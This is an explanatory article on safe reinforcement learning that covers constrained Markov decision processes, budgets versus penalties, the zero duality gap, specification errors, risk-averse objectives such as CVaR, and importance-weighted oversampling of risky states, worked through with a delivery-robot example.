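# Safe reinforcement learning: how agents are kept out of risky states, and why some methods sample those states on purpose

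## What safe reinforcement learning is, and two ways of dealing with risky states

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents can learn by trial and error, and then act on what they have learned, without causing more harm than their owners will accept. It is needed because errors outside a simulator have consequences. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mention robots that wreck their own equipment while still inexperienced, and portfolio programs whose risky choices lose the assets they manage.

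Most safe reinforcement learning methods steer the agent away from danger. A related group of methods makes dangerous situations more frequent in training or testing than they are in the world. The two groups serve different purposes, and a single project can use both.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which a program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it faces next. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a loop between an *agent*, which decides, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent acts on. For example, the agent might be a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Its *state* at any moment might be its position and battery charge. It chooses an *action*, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the robot a *reward*, a single number that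 scores the step. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it may be partly random. One complete delivery is an *episode*. The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

The *return* of an episode is its total reward, usually with a discount on rewards that arrive late:

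G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The agent seldom knows those probabilities, so it runs episodes, and the training algorithm makes an action more likely if high returns tended to follow it. For this to work, the agent must sometimes try actions that it does not yet rate highly, which is called *exploration*. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise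 takes the action it rates highest.

Exploration can lead a reinforcement learning agent into danger. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates several algorithms on a small grid called cliffworld, where an ordinary step brings a reward of −1, reaching the goal brings +50, and stepping off the cliff brings −100. The best policy follows the shortest route that keeps clear of the edge, but an agent that begins with no knowledge cannot tell the edge from any other square until it has walked off it. In a simulation, the fall only changes a number in a table and the agent can try again in the next episode, but a physical robot may be too badly damaged to try again.

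### The 2015 definition and its two families

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as the learning of policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. This definition covers methods that prevent crashes from the start as well as methods that let an agent crash many times in training before deploying a careful policy. More recent work tends to require safety in both phases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as high reward with safety constraints satisfied during training and deployment, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, defines it similarly. A method that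 allows crashes during training does not meet this goal, unless the crashes happen in a simulator and one decides not to count them.

The definition also leaves open what a risk is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition. They distinguish *exploration risks* from *domain risks*. An agent that falls into a hole it did not know about has met an exploration risk, which disappears once the agent knows enough. If a certain action can make the agent slip at random, that is a domain risk, and it remains however much experience the agent gains. The agent can only learn how often it slips and whether another action would be better.

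García and Fernández sort the methods into two families. Methods in the first family change the objective, because a policy with the best average return may still produce a rare disaster. Some maximise the worst possible return. Others subtract a penalty for risk or maximise the average subject to a constraint, and the rest use risk measures from finance. One popular measure, conditional value at risk, is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%.

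Methods in the second family keep the objective and change how the agent explores. Some give the agent outside knowledge through a sensible starting point, a set of demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning. Others use a measure of risk to decide how likely the agent is to try each action. García and Fernández's example of a good starting point is the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. Its designers used an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of candidate policies and breeds from the best. They seeded the population with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. A crash carried a huge negative reward, so an entry that crashed often could hardly have won.

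The two families overlap, as García and Fernández point out. An agent with a new objective will also explore differently. Constraints could go in either family, because the agent still maximises ordinary expected return, but over a smaller set of policies. The survey puts them in the first. That choice matters more now because, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget, has become the prevalent formalism. Safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace the unsafe ones, are closer to the second family, although they can keep working long after exploration has ended. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven popular methods on eight simulated tasks, and none was best on all of them.

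García and Fernández also point out a difficulty for both families, which is that an agent exploring at random without outside knowledge must visit a bad state before that state can be marked as bad. Some methods learn the probability of ending in an error state, and these need repeated examples of errors, such as helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies, before the estimate is any good. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the same conflict as a dilemma, since agents often start without prior knowledge and have to explore to learn safe behaviour. As an agent gets better at avoiding bad states, its own experience also contains fewer examples of them.

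### Avoiding risky states and oversampling them

This shortage of examples is the reason for the other group of methods. In *CoachNet*, Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021) observe that as training goes on, an agent spends more of its time on episodes it has already mastered, and hard ones become difficult to find. They add a second network that uses the first few steps of an episode to estimate the probability that the agent will fail. The training procedure usually stops episodes that look easy and lets the hard ones continue. The same shortage affects testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that a tester who picks situations at random needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. For a rate of one in a hundred million, that is at least a hundred million episodes. They propose concentrating the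 tests on situations where the agent is likely to fail.

Safe methods change which states the agent visits by changing its objective or the actions it may take. Oversampling changes which states appear in the training or test data by having the experimenter select conditions that the agent does not control, such as the weather, the starting position or the behaviour of other drivers. Neither procedure rewards the agent for seeking danger. The two can look alike during training because the data consist of states the agent visited, so it helps to ask whether the agent's choices or the experimenter's led to those states.

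Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) built this separation into an algorithm in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. A sampler chooses the conditions for the next episodes, favouring bad ones, and an optimiser adjusts the policy according to a risk-averse objective. The agent receives no information about the sampler's choices. The algorithm can therefore train a cautious agent on data from dangerous conditions.

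| | Avoiding risky states | Oversampling risky states |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Earn reward with little harm | Practise on rare failures, or count them |
| What is altered | The agent's objective, its exploration or its permitted actions | The share of dangerous conditions in the data |
| When it applies | During learning, after deployment or both | During training and testing, before deployment |
| Who bears the harm | The agent and whoever is near it, whenever the method lets a failure through | Nobody in a simulator; equipment and bystanders in physical trials |
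| What it can promise | A limit on expected cost or on the probability of harm, if the method's assumptions hold | In training, more practice but no limit on harm; in testing, an unbiased failure rate, given correct weights |

In the row on who bears the harm, the answer depends on where the episodes run, because oversampling is harmless only if they run somewhere safe. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues have in mind training in simulators or other safe environments. Greenberg and colleagues note that one can also control the conditions in physical settings. In their example, developers of a self-driving car collect more of their data at the riskier hours of the day. This is also oversampling, but real people share the road with the car during those hours.

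### A robot with two routes

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 10 per delivery, or a long one, which earns 6. The floor is wet in 4% of runs, and the robot falls only on wet floors. In wet runs, it falls 50% of the time on the short route, which crosses a smooth lobby, and 2.5% of the time on the long one. The overall fall rates are therefore 2% on the short route and 0.1% on the long one. We leave out discounting and assume for now that the robot commits to a route before it can sense the floor, so its policy is just the choice of route.

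The designer can record each fall in a separate signal, as a *cost* of 1, and leave the reward unchanged. Or the designer can build a penalty for falling into the reward, so that an episode with a fall has a return of −100 instead of 10 or 6.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, wet runs only | 50% | 2.5% |
| Falls, all runs | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average return, fall as a separate cost | 10 | 6 |
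| Average cost | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Average return, fall as −100 | 7.8 | 5.89 |

The short route has the higher average return, at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, compared with 0.999 × 6 − 0.001 × 100 = 5.89 for the long route. Even when a fall returns −100, an agent that maximises the average will cross the lobby and fall once in fifty deliveries. The designer would have to lower that figure below roughly −200 before the long route had the higher average. Tomilin and colleagues raise this practical objection to safety by reward alone, saying that the burden of balancing performance against safety falls on the system designer. With a separate cost, the designer can state a tolerable fall rate directly and leave the reward unchanged. Including falls in the reward is still useful because it puts every episode on a single scale, which is needed to measure how bad the worst episodes are.

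García and Fernández use "return" for the expected total reward, while Greenberg and colleagues use it for the total reward of one episode. The robot's return on the short route is therefore 7.8 in the first sense, but either 10 or −100 in the second. Questions about risk mostly concern the spread of these single-episode totals.

Greenberg and colleagues test a problem much like this robot's, a maze in which the shortest path to the goal passes through a zone that a guard may be watching. Reaching the goal earns 16 points. The guard is there in 20% of episodes and then deducts an average of 32 points, so the agent loses about 6.4 points per crossing on average, though it can lose far more than the goal is worth in a single crossing. The short path still has the best average return, but the long path does better when judged by the worst few per cent of episodes.

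### Importance weights

Suppose a tester wants to measure the robot's fall rate on the long route. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the floor will be wet about 40 times and the expected number of falls is one, which is too few to learn much from. The tester can wet the floor on purpose in half of the runs. Falls then become 12.5 times as common, but the raw count overstates the fall rate in the building, where wet floors are rare.

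The correction is to weight each run by its *importance weight*, which is its natural probability divided by the probability with which the tester drew it. A wet run has a natural probability of 4% and the tester drew it with probability 50%, so its weight is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. A dry run has a weight of 0.96 / 0.5 = 1.92. On the short route, 1,000 test runs with 500 wet floors will produce about 250 falls, a raw rate of 25%. Each of those falls counts as 0.08 of a fall, so the weighted total is 20 falls in 1,000 runs, or 2%, which is the true rate. On the long route, the same procedure gives about 12.5 falls, which have a weighted total of 1, or a rate of 0.1%.

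The idea is much older than reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces it to statistical physics in the late 1940s and early 1950s, particularly Kahn's 1949 work on neutron transport. The paper's example is the crowd at a basketball event, 5% of whom are professional players. Someone who averages the heights of 200 professionals and 100 people picked at random overestimates the crowd's average height. To correct this, each height needs a weight that restores its group to its real share of the crowd. *FIRE* (2022), a method for deciding where a computer network should run and back up its services when rare failures may occur, uses weights of the same form as the robot's. The weight for an ordinary event is one minus the true chance of a rare event, divided by one minus the chance used in sampling.

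Uesato and colleagues give the general version for conditions that vary continuously, such as the shape of a road, using probability densities instead of probabilities. They also state that for the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average, the tester must have some chance of drawing every condition under which the agent could fail. A tester who ran the robot only on wet floors would still get its fall rate right, because it never falls on dry ones. If it did, the estimate would omit those falls, and weighting could not correct for that. The tester must also use the right natural probabilities. If the floor is wet in 8% of runs but the tester believes 4%, the weighted estimate for the short route will be 2% when the true rate is 4%.

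In training, the weights determine what the agent learns. In the version where a fall means a return of −100, suppose the floor is wet in half of the training runs. Without weights, the short route averages 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5 and the long route about 4.7, so the robot learns to take the long route. Leaving out the weights in effect trains the robot for a building where the floor is wet half the time. With weights, the averages return to 7.8 and 5.89, and the robot learns to take the short route again. Greenberg and colleagues include such weights in their training updates. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues, who consider them hard to compute for their kind of task, instead shift the sampling gradually back to natural frequencies as training nears its end.

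## Stating what counts as unsafe and how much of it is allowed

Before training the delivery robot, its designer has to decide which events count as harm and how often they may happen. The designer needs to choose a number that measures harm, a limit on that number, and whether the limit applies to the average across runs, to every run or to every step, because a training algorithm can't use an instruction as vague as "the robot should rarely fall."

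### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write a safety requirement is as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that optimises one while keeping the others within limits.

A CMDP consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
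- the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
- the probabilities of the possible starting states
- a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state
- a discount factor γ
- a budget d

The problem is then to find the policy π that will

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the expected value under π. A designer can give each of several hazards its own cost and budget. A policy that meets every budget is *feasible*. For the robot, the cost is 1 at the step where it falls and 0 at all others. We set the budget at 0.005, or one fall in 200 runs, and again leave out discounting.

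Discounting is more awkward for costs than for rewards. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a cost of 1 on entering a failure state makes J_c essentially the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 100 steps adds only 0.37 to a run's discounted cost. If a robot's falls all came that late, it could fall in almost 1.4% of runs and still meet a budget of 0.5%.

### What each kind of limit permits

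*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a robot's run lasts 100 steps and each step at which it scrapes a wall has a cost of 1. Under a "doorway" policy, the robot scrapes the same door frame once in every run, at step 50. Under a "jamming" policy, it touches nothing in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it jams against a wall and scrapes it at all 100 steps. Both policies average one scrape per run.

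| Limit | Formula | Doorway policy | Jamming policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost of at most 1 | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Average cost of at most 0.01 at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.01 for every t | Forbidden | Permitted |
| At most a 1% probability of any scrape | P(cₜ > 0 for some t) ≤ 0.01 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Total cost of at most 1 in every run | P(Σ cₜ ≤ 1) = 1 | Permitted | Forbidden |
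| No scrape at any step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The limit on average total cost, known as the CMDP constraint, is among the most popular. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to the expected return, which lets an algorithm add reward and cost together. However, a small harm in every run can have the same average cost as a large harm in a few, and the constraint treats the two alike. A cap on the probability of any scrape ignores severity. Once the robot has scraped a wall, further scrapes in the same run do not count, so the constraint gives it no reason to back away.

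The last two limits in the table must hold *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. They suit cases where even one violation is unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which a single excessive torque can damage irreversibly. The limit may also vary from step to step, as when a car passes from one speed zone to another.

Process engineers often cap the probability of a violation separately at each step. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) use this kind of limit for chemical plants in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, for example to keep a temperature below a critical value with high probability. They consider limits on averages "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". But even with a low cap on each step, a violation can become likely over a long run. If violations are independent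 and each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance for the whole run can allow 0.01% per step, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step.

Some requirements do not fit the table. A designer may want to limit the variance of the return or the conditional value at risk of the cost, or to state a logical rule such as "stay out of the lobby unless the floor is dry".

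### Converting one limit into another

A designer may need to convert one kind of limit into another because the available software doesn't support the one they want. Wachi and colleagues observe that the main open-source packages mostly handle limits on total cost, either on average or almost surely.

A set of unsafe states is the easiest to convert into a cost. If each step in an unsafe state is assigned a cost of 1, the average total cost equals the average number of unsafe steps.

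A cap on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is harder to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues replace it with a stricter limit, using the inequality

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

If a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run, the probability of any unsafe step in a run is at most 1%. Capping the average at 0.01 therefore enforces the 1% limit, but it also rules out some policies that meet that limit. The jamming policy, for example, has a 1% chance of any scrape but averages one scrape per run, which is 100 times the cap on the average. The two limits are equivalent if the first failure ends the run, as a fall does for the delivery robot, because the number of unsafe steps is then either 0 or 1.

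A limit on total cost can also become a series of limits on single steps. The trick is to keep a running balance of the unspent budget. If the robot may scrape the wall five times in a run and has done so three times, it may incur a cost of at most 2 at the next step. With discounting, the balance b changes according to

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ) / γ, with b₀ = d

Wachi and colleagues treat limits on single steps as the more general kind because limits on totals can be converted into them. A limit on the average total becomes average limits per step, and an almost-sure limit on the total becomes almost-sure limits per step. However, the designer cannot write down these step limits in advance, because they depend on costs the agent has already incurred. An agent that has to respect the remaining budget exactly must also be able to observe it, so the remaining budget has to become part of the state.

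An almost-sure limit on total cost implies the same limit on the average, since the average cannot exceed a number that no run exceeds. The reverse is not true in general. The jamming policy, for example, meets the average limit but not the almost-sure one. The reverse is guaranteed only for a budget of zero, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. A designer can therefore express "never" as an average limit with a budget of zero, but this creates a theoretical difficulty, described below.

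### Safe after training or safe throughout

The CMDP constraint applies to a single policy, but training produces many, and a limit on the last one does not restrict the others. If the robot tries its two routes equally often in 10,000 training runs, it will fall about 105 times, while a budget of 0.5% would allow 50. Its final policy may still meet the budget exactly. To prevent the extra falls, the designer has to require J_c(πₖ) ≤ d for every policy πₖ that the robot uses during training, or set a limit for every run or step.

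Kushwaha and colleagues point out that most theoretical results cover only the final policy. Guarantees for intermediate policies usually need extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. For limits on average total cost, Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment, and only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. For almost-sure limits on each step, nine out of ten have one. This is partly because a limit on each step can be checked one action at a time, whereas no single run can show whether an average is within budget.

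Another option is to train on data that someone has already collected. Wachi and colleagues call this inherently safe during training because the agent takes no actions, although collecting the data may have been risky. Researchers also use terms differently. Bloor and colleagues reserve "safe reinforcement learning" for methods that enforce safety during learning and use "constrained reinforcement learning" for methods that build limits into the problem, while other researchers use "safe" for both.

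### A budget compared with a penalty

Instead of setting a budget, the designer could subtract a price λ from the reward for every fall. The average score is then 10 − 0.02λ on the short route and 6 − 0.001λ on the long one. The two are equal when

λ = (10 − 6) / (0.02 − 0.001) ≈ 210.5

At any lower price, the best policy takes the short route in every run and the robot falls in 2% of them, which is four times the budget. At any higher price, it always takes the long route and falls in 0.1%, which leaves four fifths of the budget unused. (The earlier threshold of about −200 was slightly different because a fall there also cancelled the reward for the delivery.)

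A budget lets the robot mix the two routes. If it takes the short route with probability p, its fall rate is 0.001 + 0.019p and its average return is 6 + 4p. With a budget of 0.005 for the fall rate, the best policy takes the short route in about 21% of runs and has an average return of about 6.84. No fixed penalty per fall would make this mix the only best policy.

The right penalty also depends on facts the designer may not know. If the floor is wet in 8% of runs instead of 4%, both fall rates double and the threshold drops to about 105. A penalty of 150 per fall would then always send the robot down the long route, whereas in the drier building it would always send it down the short one. A budget of 0.5% allows the same fall rate in both buildings, and only the best mixture of routes changes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues,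 2021) makes the general point that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which are assumed to be unknown. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) says that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem.

A penalty is still the better choice when the designer knows how large it should be. If a fall causes 150 units of repair work and no other harm, the short route is worth 7 per run and the long one 5.85. The robot should then take the short route every time, and a budget of 0.5% would only lower the average value per run.

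### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that involves no chance, but this is not guaranteed once there is a budget. One of the robot's two fixed choices exceeds the budget and the other stays under it, so only a random mixture of the two uses the budget exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues mention random policies in connection with several constraints, but the robot needs a random policy even with a single constraint.

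Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

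No fixed set of rewards for being in the three places reliably leads to this policy. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the agent never needs to visit the one with the lower reward. If the two regions have the same reward and it is higher than the base's, the agent can stay in one region forever. If it is lower than the base's, the agent returns to the base after every visit and spends half its time there. If all three places have the same reward, every policy earns the same amount, including those that break the constraints.

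The general theory replaces the policy with its *occupation measure*, the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares. If there are finitely many states and actions, finding the best policy is then a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. The robot's program maximises 10x + 6y subject to 0.02x + 0.001y ≤ 0.005 and x + y = 1, where x and y are the shares for the short and long routes. In larger problems, the program also requires that the agent enters each state as often as the transition probabilities allow. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to problems with a countably infinite number of states, and proves that a policy that does not change over time can be optimal.

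A randomized policy may be optimal without being what the designer intended. On the 21% of runs that go through the lobby, the robot falls at four times the permitted rate, but the cautious runs keep the average within the limit. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to CMDPs because an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent overcaution.

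### The zero duality gap

Prices and budgets are closely related even though no single price produces the robot's best policy. To see how, combine the return and the constraint into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The variable λ ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. This value is never below the best return of a feasible policy, because a feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so the second term doesn't lower L below the policy's return. The lowest g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*.

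For the robot, L is 10 − 0.015λ on the short route and 6 + 0.004λ on the long one. The larger of the two falls until λ reaches 210.5, then rises. Its lowest value is 6.84, which equals the best return within the budget, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not choose at random, its best return within the budget would be 6, but the bound would still be 6.84, leaving a gap of 0.84.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general under three assumptions: rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the designer can choose any policy, including randomized ones. The result is not obvious, because average return and cost are not convex functions of the policy, and nonconvex problems often have a gap.

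The proof uses the fact that any two policies can be mixed to give a third whose average return and average costs lie a chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The best achievable return therefore rises less and less steeply as the budget grows. For the robot, each additional 0.1 percentage points of permitted falls adds about 0.21 to the best return until the budget reaches 2%. The multiplier is the slope of this curve, which is 210.5 per fall below 2% and zero above it, because the robot can then take the short route every time without breaking the limit.

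Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within an error ε in each state, the resulting occupation measures differ by at most ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, but a sufficiently flexible network can make it as small as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, so the algorithms that solve CMDPs have to deal with that problem.

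The result also depends on using a single set of transition probabilities. A designer who is unsure how often floors are wet might require the budget to hold for every rate within a range. For such worst-case constraints, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a nonzero duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

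Even with a gap of zero, knowing the right penalty is not enough to find the right policy. With a penalty of 210.5 per fall, the short route, the long route and every mixture of them score the same, so an algorithm that has found this penalty may still return the policy that always crosses the lobby. The 2021 paper with the monitoring example, by the four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem, raises this problem and proposes continuing to adjust the penalty after training, while the agent is at work. The agent then switches between policies as the penalty changes, and its long-run averages meet the constraints even if no single policy along the way does.

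### Errors in the specification

This theory doesn't help if the designer has chosen the wrong cost or budget. Suppose the robot's cost counts falls but not collisions with visitors. The robot could bump into people in the lobby every day while its measured cost stayed at 0.5%. The training data would not show these collisions, because the algorithm receives only the costs that someone defined. The designer would learn of the error through complaints, damage reports or tests that record harm independently of the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues mention two sets of environments, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, for testing whether agents avoid unwanted side effects.

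A total cost can also hide which kinds of unsafe behavior produced it. In one task of the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, a simulated car incurs costs for hazards, for touching vases and for the velocity of vases, and the benchmark reports only the total. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each component its own limit. The total cost averaged 7.40 when they relaxed only the limit on hazards and 7.53 when they relaxed only the limit on vase velocity, but the hazard cost was 5.89 in one case and 2.36 in the other. Someone who cared mainly about hazards could not have seen this difference in the totals, which is a good reason to record the components separately.

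Another error is to limit the average cost when the designer cares about individual runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents on a similar driving task with a budget of 25. With a constraint on the average, the agents met the budget, with a mean cost of 24.4. But they exceeded it in 36.4% of episodes, and the cost in those episodes averaged 46.0, so the remaining episodes must have averaged about 12. A histogram of costs per episode would make the problem obvious.

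They then penalised only the part of each episode's cost above 25, aiming to bring the average excess down to zero. Because an excess cannot be negative, an average of zero would amount to an almost-sure limit on total cost. The agents still exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes, though by a smaller margin, and their return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3. These figures come from five training runs on a single task, but the researchers report the same pattern on other tasks.

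The designer may also set a budget that no policy can meet. The robot's long route has a fall rate of 0.1%, so a budget of 0.05% is impossible. An algorithm that raises the cost multiplier whenever the cost is over budget will then keep raising it forever, while the cost stays flat above the budget even though the policy is as cautious as it can be. The same pattern can appear when a feasible policy exists but the algorithm has not found it. To help tell the two cases apart, the designer can train an agent to minimise cost alone and see how low the cost goes.

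A budget that policies can only just meet causes a milder form of the same problem. If the robot's budget is exactly 0.1%, the long route meets it with nothing to spare, and Slater's condition fails. The condition also fails for any budget of zero, including Moghimi and Ávila Pires's limit on the average excess. The measured excess is never negative, so the penalty weight can rise after a bad batch of episodes but cannot fall after a good one. They solved this by tolerating a small positive excess, which lets the weight fall once the agent is within the tolerance.

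## Choosing an objective that weighs bad outcomes more heavily

In risk-averse reinforcement learning, the robot's designer changes the quantity that training maximises, instead of adding a budget, so that bad runs count for more than good ones. The return has to include the harm for this to work, so we again give a run with a fall a return of −100. The short route returns 10 in 98% of runs and −100 in 2%, and the long route returns 6 in 99.9% and −100 in 0.1%. A *risk-neutral* agent, which maximises the average return, prefers the short route because it averages 7.8, compared with 5.894 for the long route.

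### Scoring a spread of returns

The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

E[R] − β Var(R)

R is the return of one run, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. The variance is about 237 on the short route and 11 on the long one, so the long route scores higher once β exceeds 0.0084. García and Fernández object that variance penalises unusually good runs as much as unusually bad ones. For example, a third route that had no falls and returned 6 in 98% of runs and 116 in the other 2% would also have a variance of 237. With β = 0.02 it would score 3.5, below the long route's 5.7, even though the long route never returns more than 6, the third route's worst result.

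Exponential utility, also called the entropic objective, is

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)]

with θ > 0 for a risk-averse agent. For small θ it is close to E[R] − (θ/2) Var(R), which is the mean-variance objective again. As θ grows, the worst runs dominate. With θ = 0.05 the short route scores −25.4 and the long one 2.4. With θ = 0.2 the scores are −80.4 and −65.5, and both approach −100 as θ increases further.

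*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) uses the exponential form to keep an agent inside a set of safe states. The chance of staying safe along a path is the product of the chances at each step. That product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so maximising long-run survival is a problem of this type. With a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step, an agent has a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. The method uses two controllers. The first maximises the survival rate assuming the second makes the worst possible choices, while the second minimises the ordinary running cost.

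A worst-case objective maximises the lowest possible return. For the robot this is −100 on both routes, so the objective ranks them equally, and never leaving the charging dock scores higher than either, with a return of 0. García and Fernández report an experiment in which a worst-case learning algorithm, on a cliff grid with random slips, was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good. A milder version disregards the lowest returns up to a total probability of α and maximises the α-quantile, known in finance as value at risk. With α set to 5%, the quantile is 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The falls are among the disregarded returns, so the agent goes back to crossing the lobby.

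Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst outcomes instead of reporting where they begin. For returns, its general formula is

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }

The maximum occurs when y is the α-quantile. On the short route, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 2% with a fall and another 3% without one, so the CVaR is (2 × (−100) + 3 × 10) / 5 = −34. On the long route, it is (0.1 × (−100) + 4.9 × 6) / 5 = 3.88. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore takes the long route at this level, and at any other level between 0.1% and about 52%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at 0.1% or below it is the worst case for both routes.

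Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) note that this definition is correct if the return has zero probability of exactly equaling the quantile. The robot's returns don't meet that condition. On the short route, the 5% quantile is 10 and every run returns 10 or less, so the simple definition averages all the runs, giving 7.8, and a robot that maximized it would be risk-neutral.

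| Objective | Short route | Long route | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.8 | 5.89 | The spread of returns |
| Average minus 0.02 × variance | 3.1 | 5.7 | Whether a deviation is good or bad |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 | −25.4 | 2.4 | Nothing, but a few very bad runs can swamp the rest |
| Worst case | −100 | −100 | How likely each return is |
| 5% quantile | 10 | 6 | How bad the runs below it are |
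| 5% CVaR | −34 | 3.88 | Differences among the best 95% of runs |

### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method estimates from sampled episodes how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the objective, and then moves the parameters in the direction of improvement. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the version for CVaR. One update goes as follows:

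1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record each return.
2. Sort the returns and find the α-quantile v. With 1,000 episodes and α = 5%, v is the 50th lowest return.
3. Drop every episode whose return is above v.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight R − v, which is zero or negative.
5. Change the parameters so that the actions in those episodes become less likely, most of all in the episodes furthest below v.

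As a formula, the estimated gradient is

(1 / αN) × Σ (Rᵢ − v) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum runs over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v and the second over the steps of each episode.

The 950 episodes above v only help to locate the quantile. An agent that needs 1,000 usable episodes per update must therefore run 20,000 at the 5% level and 100,000 at the 1% level. Greenberg and colleagues say this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α.

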